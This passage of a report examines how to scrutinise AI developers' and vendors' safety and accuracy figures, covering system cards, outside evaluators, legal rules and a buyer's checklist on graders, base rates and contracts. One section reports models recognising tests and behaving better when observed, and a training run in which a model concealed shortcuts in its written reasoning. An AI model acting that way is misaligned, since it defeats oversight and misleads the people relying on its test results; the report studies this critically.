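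OpenAI also changed GPT-6.2 in response to test results. It found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. It also placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its "High" category for AI self-improvement, making it the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to customers.

Outsiders still cannot tell how strict the standard is. OpenAI did not have to publish the scores that stopped GPT-6.1, and GPT-6.2 went on sale in November after performing about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. That would be consistent with a rule that a new model must not be clearly worse than the last one, which could let small declines accumulate while each release still passed. Mowshowitz also objects that the same score on the same test may represent a greater danger as models become more capable.

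Anthropic has a similar problem with thresholds. In the biology exercise, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its next threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what higher score would have changed that conclusion. If a company sets the line only after seeing the result, the score can inform its decision but not constrain it. However, a fixed pass mark on an imperfect test could stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through. A company could name the number in advance, keep the discretion to depart from it, and explain any departure in the card.

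### Tests that the model recognises

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If a model misbehaved in 2% of real tasks but recognised three-quarters of its tests and behaved perfectly in those, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%. If the next version recognised nine-tenths of the tests, the measured rate would drop to 0.2%, although customers would see no improvement. Ventilation holes in cigarettes similarly lowered the readings from smoking machines, though cigarette makers added those holes themselves.

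One way to catch this is to read the model's written reasoning, but that evidence can become less reliable too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised the model for taking shortcuts in its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have shown a large improvement, at least part of which was concealment. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Argon's card as updated on 13 October, the day Google published this account.

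OpenAI acknowledged some of these limits six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, adding that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should weigh it against the findings on evaluation awareness. The critique *GPT-6 Astra* questions several of the card's alignment claims and argues that the combination to fear is a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better. OpenAI's correction partly addresses that criticism, but anyone who read only the first version would have missed it.

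Private test material involves the same trade-off that Cursor faced. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether experiments will support given hypotheses. OpenAI obtained 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers during training. But 21 results are a small sample, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without them.

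### What outside evaluators found

All three laboratories publish their own tests, but the most informative checks have come from people with access to a company's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. This matters because AI that accelerates its own development could outpace the safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, included an updated threshold for automated AI research. It also included a review of the company's misalignment assessment, but the reviewer was Claude, Anthropic's own model, and therefore not independent. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described METR's testing as consistent with its own assessment of AI research ability.

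METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the change. Mowshowitz gives the estimate as about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR concluded that the company had understated the acceleration. Readers could not have discovered this from the report alone, because the comparison required internal data.

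Readers also have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but a company could give it for hiding almost any evidence about how it speeds up its research.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) set out each company's terms.

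| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI may request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require narrow redactions | OpenAI may remove confidential information |

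Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and answer to the government, while METR depends on Anthropic's continued permission. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's terms cover more organisations, but their term "confidential information" could include a great deal. It would help if each company published a count of what it removed and the evaluator stated whether the missing material would change a reader's view.

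Outside testing before release can also be rushed. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. In response to the testing, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the task the earlier version had failed. The test can't show how far that improvement extends to requests that OpenAI's staff had not just learned about.

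Companies often summarise outside evaluators' findings in their own system cards, which adds another chance for error. Anthropic corrected two sections of its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview a day after publication because they did not reflect the latest version of a report by Eleos AI Research, and it disclosed the change in a log at the front of the card. Buyers should still read the evaluator's own report where one exists.

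### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

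A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. To calculate perplexity over *n* tokens, a tester multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then takes the *n*th root of one over the result. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. If a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

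Perplexity is attractive as a common metric because it applies to any text and needs no grader or decision about how severe an error is. It also still measures progress after question-and-answer benchmarks have become saturated.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate. But his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program, which can make it much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A laboratory close to the limit could therefore shift its effort from text prediction to reinforcement learning, where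 models can also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

A company under a limit would also have the opposite incentive from one advertising a product, since it would want a score just bad enough to stay within the limit. It could choose test text of a kind its model had seen little of, or report the figure for an earlier stage of training. The score also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If one model reads a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2, although both models gave the whole word the same probability. Testers could fix this by calculating perplexity per character on a shared, secret set of texts, much as NIST does with its photographs. That would not answer Kaplan's main objection, because the result would still measure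 only one ability.

### False statements about catastrophic risk

Laboratories that misstate their safety results are subject to general rules on deceptive selling, and since 2025 lawmakers have added more specific ones. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

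The law covers only part of what a system card contains. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. The law could cover an inflated score for bioweapons safeguards, but almost certainly not a misleading hallucination rate. It also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

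Another gap is the law's definition of a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer. If that count includes all their training, these models fall outside the definition. Anthropic could still be liable for misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk if it has trained any model above that threshold.

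The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is less demanding. Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risk, which EU law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must assess severe risks, send a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office and, with some exceptions, use independent external evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information. The full reports go to officials, so buyers may see only summaries.

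### Anthropic's statement to investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must also be accurate in their registration documents. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the filing an American company makes before listing its shares, that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had decided this "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. The next day, Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 system card for not treating what seems to be the same threshold as crossed.

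Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement in the final registration document without proving that the company intended to mislead. This gives a company reason to describe dangers in full, since a risk it has disclosed is harder to sue over. On its product pages, it has reason to play those dangers down. Buyers can easily compare the two, and if the marketing is much more confident about safety than the filing, the filing is probably the better guide.

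### The suits by Arizona and California

Two states sued OpenAI in 2026 over its statements about safety. No court has ruled on the allegations. Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes alleges that the company's public statements deceived Arizonans about the safety of ChatGPT, its consumer chatbot (*Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, Arizona Attorney General's Office).

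California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The office presents the case as a response to cybersecurity incidents. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims.

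The public nuisance claim does not depend on any advertised number, because a public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with rights everyone shares, such as public safety. A state can therefore argue that risky testing was unlawful even if the company described it accurately. A deception claim depends on what OpenAI told people and how they would reasonably have understood it. OpenAI could point to the cautions in its system cards, including the one it added in September. The states could reply that ordinary ChatGPT users don't read system cards, and cite the FTC's holding that Litton's fine print did not correct its headline.

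A lawsuit gives a state access that readers of system cards lack, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other. Arizona and California could therefore compare OpenAI's public statements with test results it never published, although a judge might keep those results sealed. A court might also dismiss broad assurances of safety as puffery.

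## How to examine a vendor's number step by step

A state that sues an AI company can demand its unpublished test results. Buyers can only ask for them, but a vendor that wants the sale has good reason to answer. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most work, so a buyer can reject a clearly unreliable figure after one email and spend staff time only on figures that pass the early steps.

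### Restating the claim

Suppose a vendor advertises an AI scribe that is "99% accurate". Nobody can check that claim, because it doesn't specify what the company counted. The buyer should first rewrite it as a sentence that could turn out to be false, such as "Two doctors checked 2,000 notes that version 4 drafted from consultations at three clinics, and 99% of the notes contained no unsupported statement that could change a patient's treatment." Someone could recheck those notes and find that the true share was 96%.

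The buyer can then send the sentence to the vendor and ask for corrections. A vendor may answer a general question about performance with a slogan, as happened on many of the GovAI Coalition's forms, but it has to accept a specific sentence or explain what is wrong with it. It also helps to ask what test result would make the company withdraw the claim.

The vendor's first correction is often to the unit being counted. If the 99% accuracy figure refers to sentences and a note has 30 of them, a clinic that writes 200 notes a day would get about 60 errors daily. Buyers should always convert a rate into errors per day or month of their own work, because their staff will have to deal with those errors.

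### The mix of cases

One way to read the accuracy Workado advertised is that its detector is right 98% of the time on both human and AI-written text. If a university ran such a detector on 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, it would flag 98 of the AI-written essays and 18 of the 900 human ones. About one in six of those 116 flags would be wrong. If AI had written half of the essays, only 10 of 500 flags would be wrong.

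Workado's model caught only about 53% of AI-written text outside academic writing, according to the FTC. The result for a university also depends on how often the detector flags human writing.

| Per 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written | Catches 98%, wrongly flags 2% | Catches 53%, wrongly flags 2% | Catches 53%, wrongly flags 47% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 98 | 53 | 53 |
| Human essays flagged | 18 | 18 | 423 |
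| All flags | 116 | 71 | 476 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 16% | 25% | 89% |
| AI-written essays missed | 2 | 47 | 47 |
| Overall accuracy | 98% | 93.5% | 53% |

As with the X-ray software, the 93.5% overall accuracy doesn't show how many cases the detector misses. To do this calculation, a buyer needs the vendor to provide the share of real cases the product catches and the share of other cases it wrongly flags. The buyer has to supply the base rate, perhaps by checking a random sample by hand. A buyer who can't find the base rate can run the calculation with a low guess and a high one.

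### Checking the graders

The vendor also needed someone or something to decide which outputs were errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 health care studies that used AI models as graders, and 90 of them used a model from OpenAI. AI graders can favour longer answers, the first of two answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and answers from related models. A buyer should therefore ask whether the grader and the product run on the same developer's model.

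To check an AI grader, the vendor can have two qualified people mark a random sample of the same outputs without seeing its verdicts or each other's. The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which two graders reach the same verdict. Some agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

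In *CheckerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that write fault-finding programs, an AI grader agreed with the majority of three people on 92.7% of 600 verdicts. The grader and the majority each gave a positive verdict about 55% of the time, so random marking at those rates would have produced 50.6% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.927 − 0.506) ÷ (1 − 0.506), or 0.85, which is very good.

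When errors are rare, an AI grader can miss most of them and still have high raw agreement with a doctor. Suppose the doctor and the AI grader each flag 5 of 100 notes, but only one note is flagged by both. They agree on 92 notes, because they both flagged one and neither flagged 91. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is only 0.16. The AI grader missed four of the five notes that the doctor flagged.

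*EJAI* (2026), a study of AI tools for environmental justice questions about data centres, reports 89.5% agreement among two people and GPT-4o on whether statements were faithful to their sources. But a version of kappa for three graders was only 0.25, and kappa for the two people alone was 0.34.

Some researchers think kappa is too harsh on lopsided data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it for that reason and reports raw agreement and two alternatives. One of them, PABAK, doubles the raw agreement and subtracts one, which would give the AI grader in the example above a high score of 0.84. A buyer can avoid this dispute by asking for the four counts behind the statistic: how many outputs both graders flagged, only the person flagged, only the AI flagged, and neither flagged. If errors are rare, the sample should include extra faulty outputs, since five are too few to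 show how often a grader misses them.

Buyers who set a pass mark for a grader should name the statistic it applies to. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written reports on humanitarian emergencies, describes a project plan that required agreement of at least 0.7 without naming the statistic. All four AI graders passed on raw agreement, but only one passed on kappa. Another grader's kappa was 0.76 on reports by professionals but 0.47 on machine-written ones, so a vendor should check its grader on the kind of text its product writes.

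Two people rarely agree perfectly, so their agreement is a realistic upper limit for how well an AI grader can agree with a person. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which tests models on Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, while the AI grader scored 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other. Most of the AI grader's mistakes were lenient, and a vendor has little reason to correct mistakes that raise its product's score.

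### Correcting an AI grader's score

A grader's mistakes also shift the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of an AI grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If a product is right 95% of the time, this grader will mark 87% of its answers as correct (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3). If a product is right half the time, the grader will mark 60% as correct. The grader makes the good product look worse and the bad one look better, which shrinks the gap from 45 points to 27.

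Anyone who knows both acceptance rates can recover the actual accuracy by subtracting the rate for incorrect answers from the reported score, then dividing by the difference between the two rates: (0.87 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.95. But the vendor has to estimate the rates from answers that people have graded. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a five-point margin of error on that 95% would take about 700 such answers if half were correct, or roughly 400 if more than 90% were correct. Having AI grade more answers would not reduce the number people need to grade.

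Comparisons between products need extra care because a grader may judge one product's answers less reliably than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but two AI graders put it about 12 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened that gap to 22 points with one grader and 33 with the other. A vendor that claims to beat a rival should have checked its grader against human judgments separately for each company's outputs.

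### Computing the uncertainty

Pieces Technologies needs about 300,000 reviewed cases with no severe errors to support its claim of less than 1 severe error per 100,000, because finding no errors in *n* cases shows only that the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3 ÷ *n*. If reviewers find one severe error, the requirement rises to about 474,000 cases.

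Medical researchers have long used this "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons and credits a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it when a side effect of concern never appeared in the trials.

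The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough its detection methods were. If reviewers catch only half of the severe errors, 300,000 cases with no severe errors found are consistent with a true rate of 2 per 100,000, and the vendor would need 600,000 such cases to support its claim. The vendor can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors among the cases, though these may be easier to spot than natural ones.

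The cases also have to be independent. Ten drafts from the same recording, or 10,000 notes from five doctors who all speak clearly, provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

### What the vendor left out

A company may have tried many versions before it found the one it advertises. Suppose it tests 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on 225 cases each. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 225), or 2 points. The best of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the winner will score about 93.7%.

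The real excess is often smaller because versions of one product tend to fail on the same cases. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 related versions may need only as large a statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. If half the variance in the 20 scores came from luck that the versions shared, the winner's excess would be 2.6 points instead of 3.7.

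*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this excess at between 0.09 and 3.86 points for the top scores on 14 public benchmarks. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases in its top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Keeping a test private doesn't help, because chance causes the excess even when no answers leak. Quadrupling the number of test cases would halve it, and a vendor can remove it by retesting only the winning version on fresh cases and advertising that result.

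A vendor may also leave out the starting rate. "40% fewer errors" could describe a fall from 10 errors per 100 notes to 6, or from 10 per 100,000 to 6. A hospital that writes 50,000 notes a year would avoid 2,000 errors in the first case but only two in the second. The buyer should ask for both rates, and whether the comparison is with a rival, a human or the vendor's own older version. If the older version made no errors in the test, the percentage change is undefined. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* notes that one recommendation for medical studies in that position is to report only the absolute difference.

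The number of attempts behind a score matters too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a Google benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers scored 18 models in several ways, three of which give very different impressions of the best five.

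| What counts as a pass | Result for the best five models |
|---|---|
| A right answer on one try | 96% to 98% |
| All four variants right, with several tries allowed at each | 100% |
| All four variants right on repeated attempts, with no failures | 86% on average, from 80.5% to 92.4% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these. The 100% is relevant to someone who can recognise a wrong answer and try again, and the 86% to a company whose software acts unsupervised. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) warns that small error rates compound over many steps. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step task succeeds 54% of the time and a 30-step task 40%.

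Google's researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. This makes the test harder than everyday use, so the 86% is not a general rate for easy questions. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so a product that handles only text might do better.

### Testing on the buyer's own cases

Even a well-documented figure describes the vendor's cases. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* advises people to devise their own tests from what they need AI to do. A hospital choosing between two scribes could proceed as follows:

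1. Draw 300 recent consultations at random, with patients' consent, and keep them from the vendors until the test.
2. Write down what counts as a serious error, and have two clinicians try the definition on 20 practice notes to find out where they disagree.
3. Run both scribes on all 300 recordings with the settings that customers get, and run 50 of the recordings several times to check consistency.
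4. Remove the product names, shuffle the notes, and have both clinicians grade every note against its recording or transcript.
5. Have a third clinician settle disagreements, and record how often they occurred.

At five minutes a note, grading takes each clinician about 25 hours per product. If 10% of a scribe's notes contain a serious error, the margin of error will be about 3.4 points.

Because both scribes worked from the same recordings, the hospital can compare them using only the consultations where one failed and the other did not. Suppose scribe A alone failed on 15 and scribe B alone on 30. If the two were equally good, those 45 failures should split like 45 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would then occur only about 4% of the time, so the hospital would have fairly good evidence that A is better. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would occur about 30% of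 the time, so that result would be only weak evidence.

A 300-note test can refute a claim of 1 severe error per 100,000 notes, but it can't confirm it. If the claim were true, the chance of finding any severe errors in 300 notes would be about 0.3%, so finding even one would be strong evidence against it. Finding none would show only that the rate is probably below 1%.

### Writing the definition into the contract

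An advertised figure may not bind the vendor after the sale, because many software contracts state that the written agreement replaces anything the parties said earlier, which could include claims in the brochure. The buyer should therefore put its restated version of the claim into the contract as a warranty, along with the definition of an error, borderline examples, the unit being counted, the grading procedure and the consequences of a breach.

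The contract also needs a rule for telling a breach from bad luck. Suppose a vendor warrants that no more than 2% of notes will contain a serious error, and the hospital grades a random 400 notes every quarter. A scribe exactly at the limit would produce eight faulty notes on average. If 14 or more count as a failure, that scribe would fail by chance in about 3% of quarters, and one with a true rate of 4% would fail in nearly three-quarters of them. Over three years, a scribe whose true rate never exceeded the limit could have up to about a one-in-three chance of failing at least once. A failure should therefore first trigger a larger sample at the vendor's expense, and refunds and termination can follow if it confirms the problem.

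Audit rights let the buyer check the vendor's evidence. They should cover the graded cases, the graders' instructions, and the number of versions the vendor tested before choosing which result to report. If the vendor considers its test material secret, an independent reviewer can inspect it under a duty of confidentiality. The buyer should also reserve the right to share its own results with other customers, because a vendor's standard terms may restrict benchmarking.

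An update can make every earlier test out of date. The contract should require the vendor to give notice before the model changes, including when a supplier changes the underlying model. The buyer could then repeat its test on fresh cases and stay on the old version until the new one passes. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders confirm which model they are using, so running a small fixed set of cases every week to look for sudden changes also makes sense. If the vendor measures its warranted rate with an AI grader, the contract should also name the grader's version, because a new grader can change the rate even if the product stays the same.

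A small clinic may not get all of these terms. The most valuable is probably the right to end the contract without penalty after a failed retest, since the clinic can use it without going to court.

### Questions to ask

A modest score that the vendor explains openly is not a reason to reject the product, and neither is a vendor's refusal to reveal test questions it still uses. If the vendor gives an answer in the right-hand column, the buyer should give the number no weight, though the product may still be good.

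| Question | Answer that should end the discussion |
|---|---|
| What specific, checkable sentence does the figure stand for? | "It's a general indication of quality." |
| What counts as an error, and how serious must it be? | The definition is confidential. |
| What does the company count errors per? | It doesn't know or won't say. |
| Where did the test cases come from? | The model had trained on them. |
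| What share of real cases does a detector catch, and how often does it raise a false alarm? | Only overall accuracy is available. |
| Who graded the outputs, and how often did two graders agree? | Nobody kept a record. |
| If an AI model graded them, how did its verdicts compare with people's? | Nobody compared them. |
| How many cases did reviewers check, and how many errors did they find? | None in 5,000, for a claim of 1 per 100,000. |
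| How many versions did the company test before choosing this result? | It has no record, and it didn't retest the winner. |
| For a claimed improvement, what were the old and new rates? | It will give only the percentage change. |
| For software that acts unsupervised, how often does it succeed on every repeated attempt? | Nobody has run the same case twice. |
| Which version did the company test, and is it the one on sale? | An older one, with no evidence that the result carries over. |
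| May the buyer test the product on its own cases before signing? | No. |
| Will the company put the sentence into the contract? | No, but it will keep advertising the figure. |
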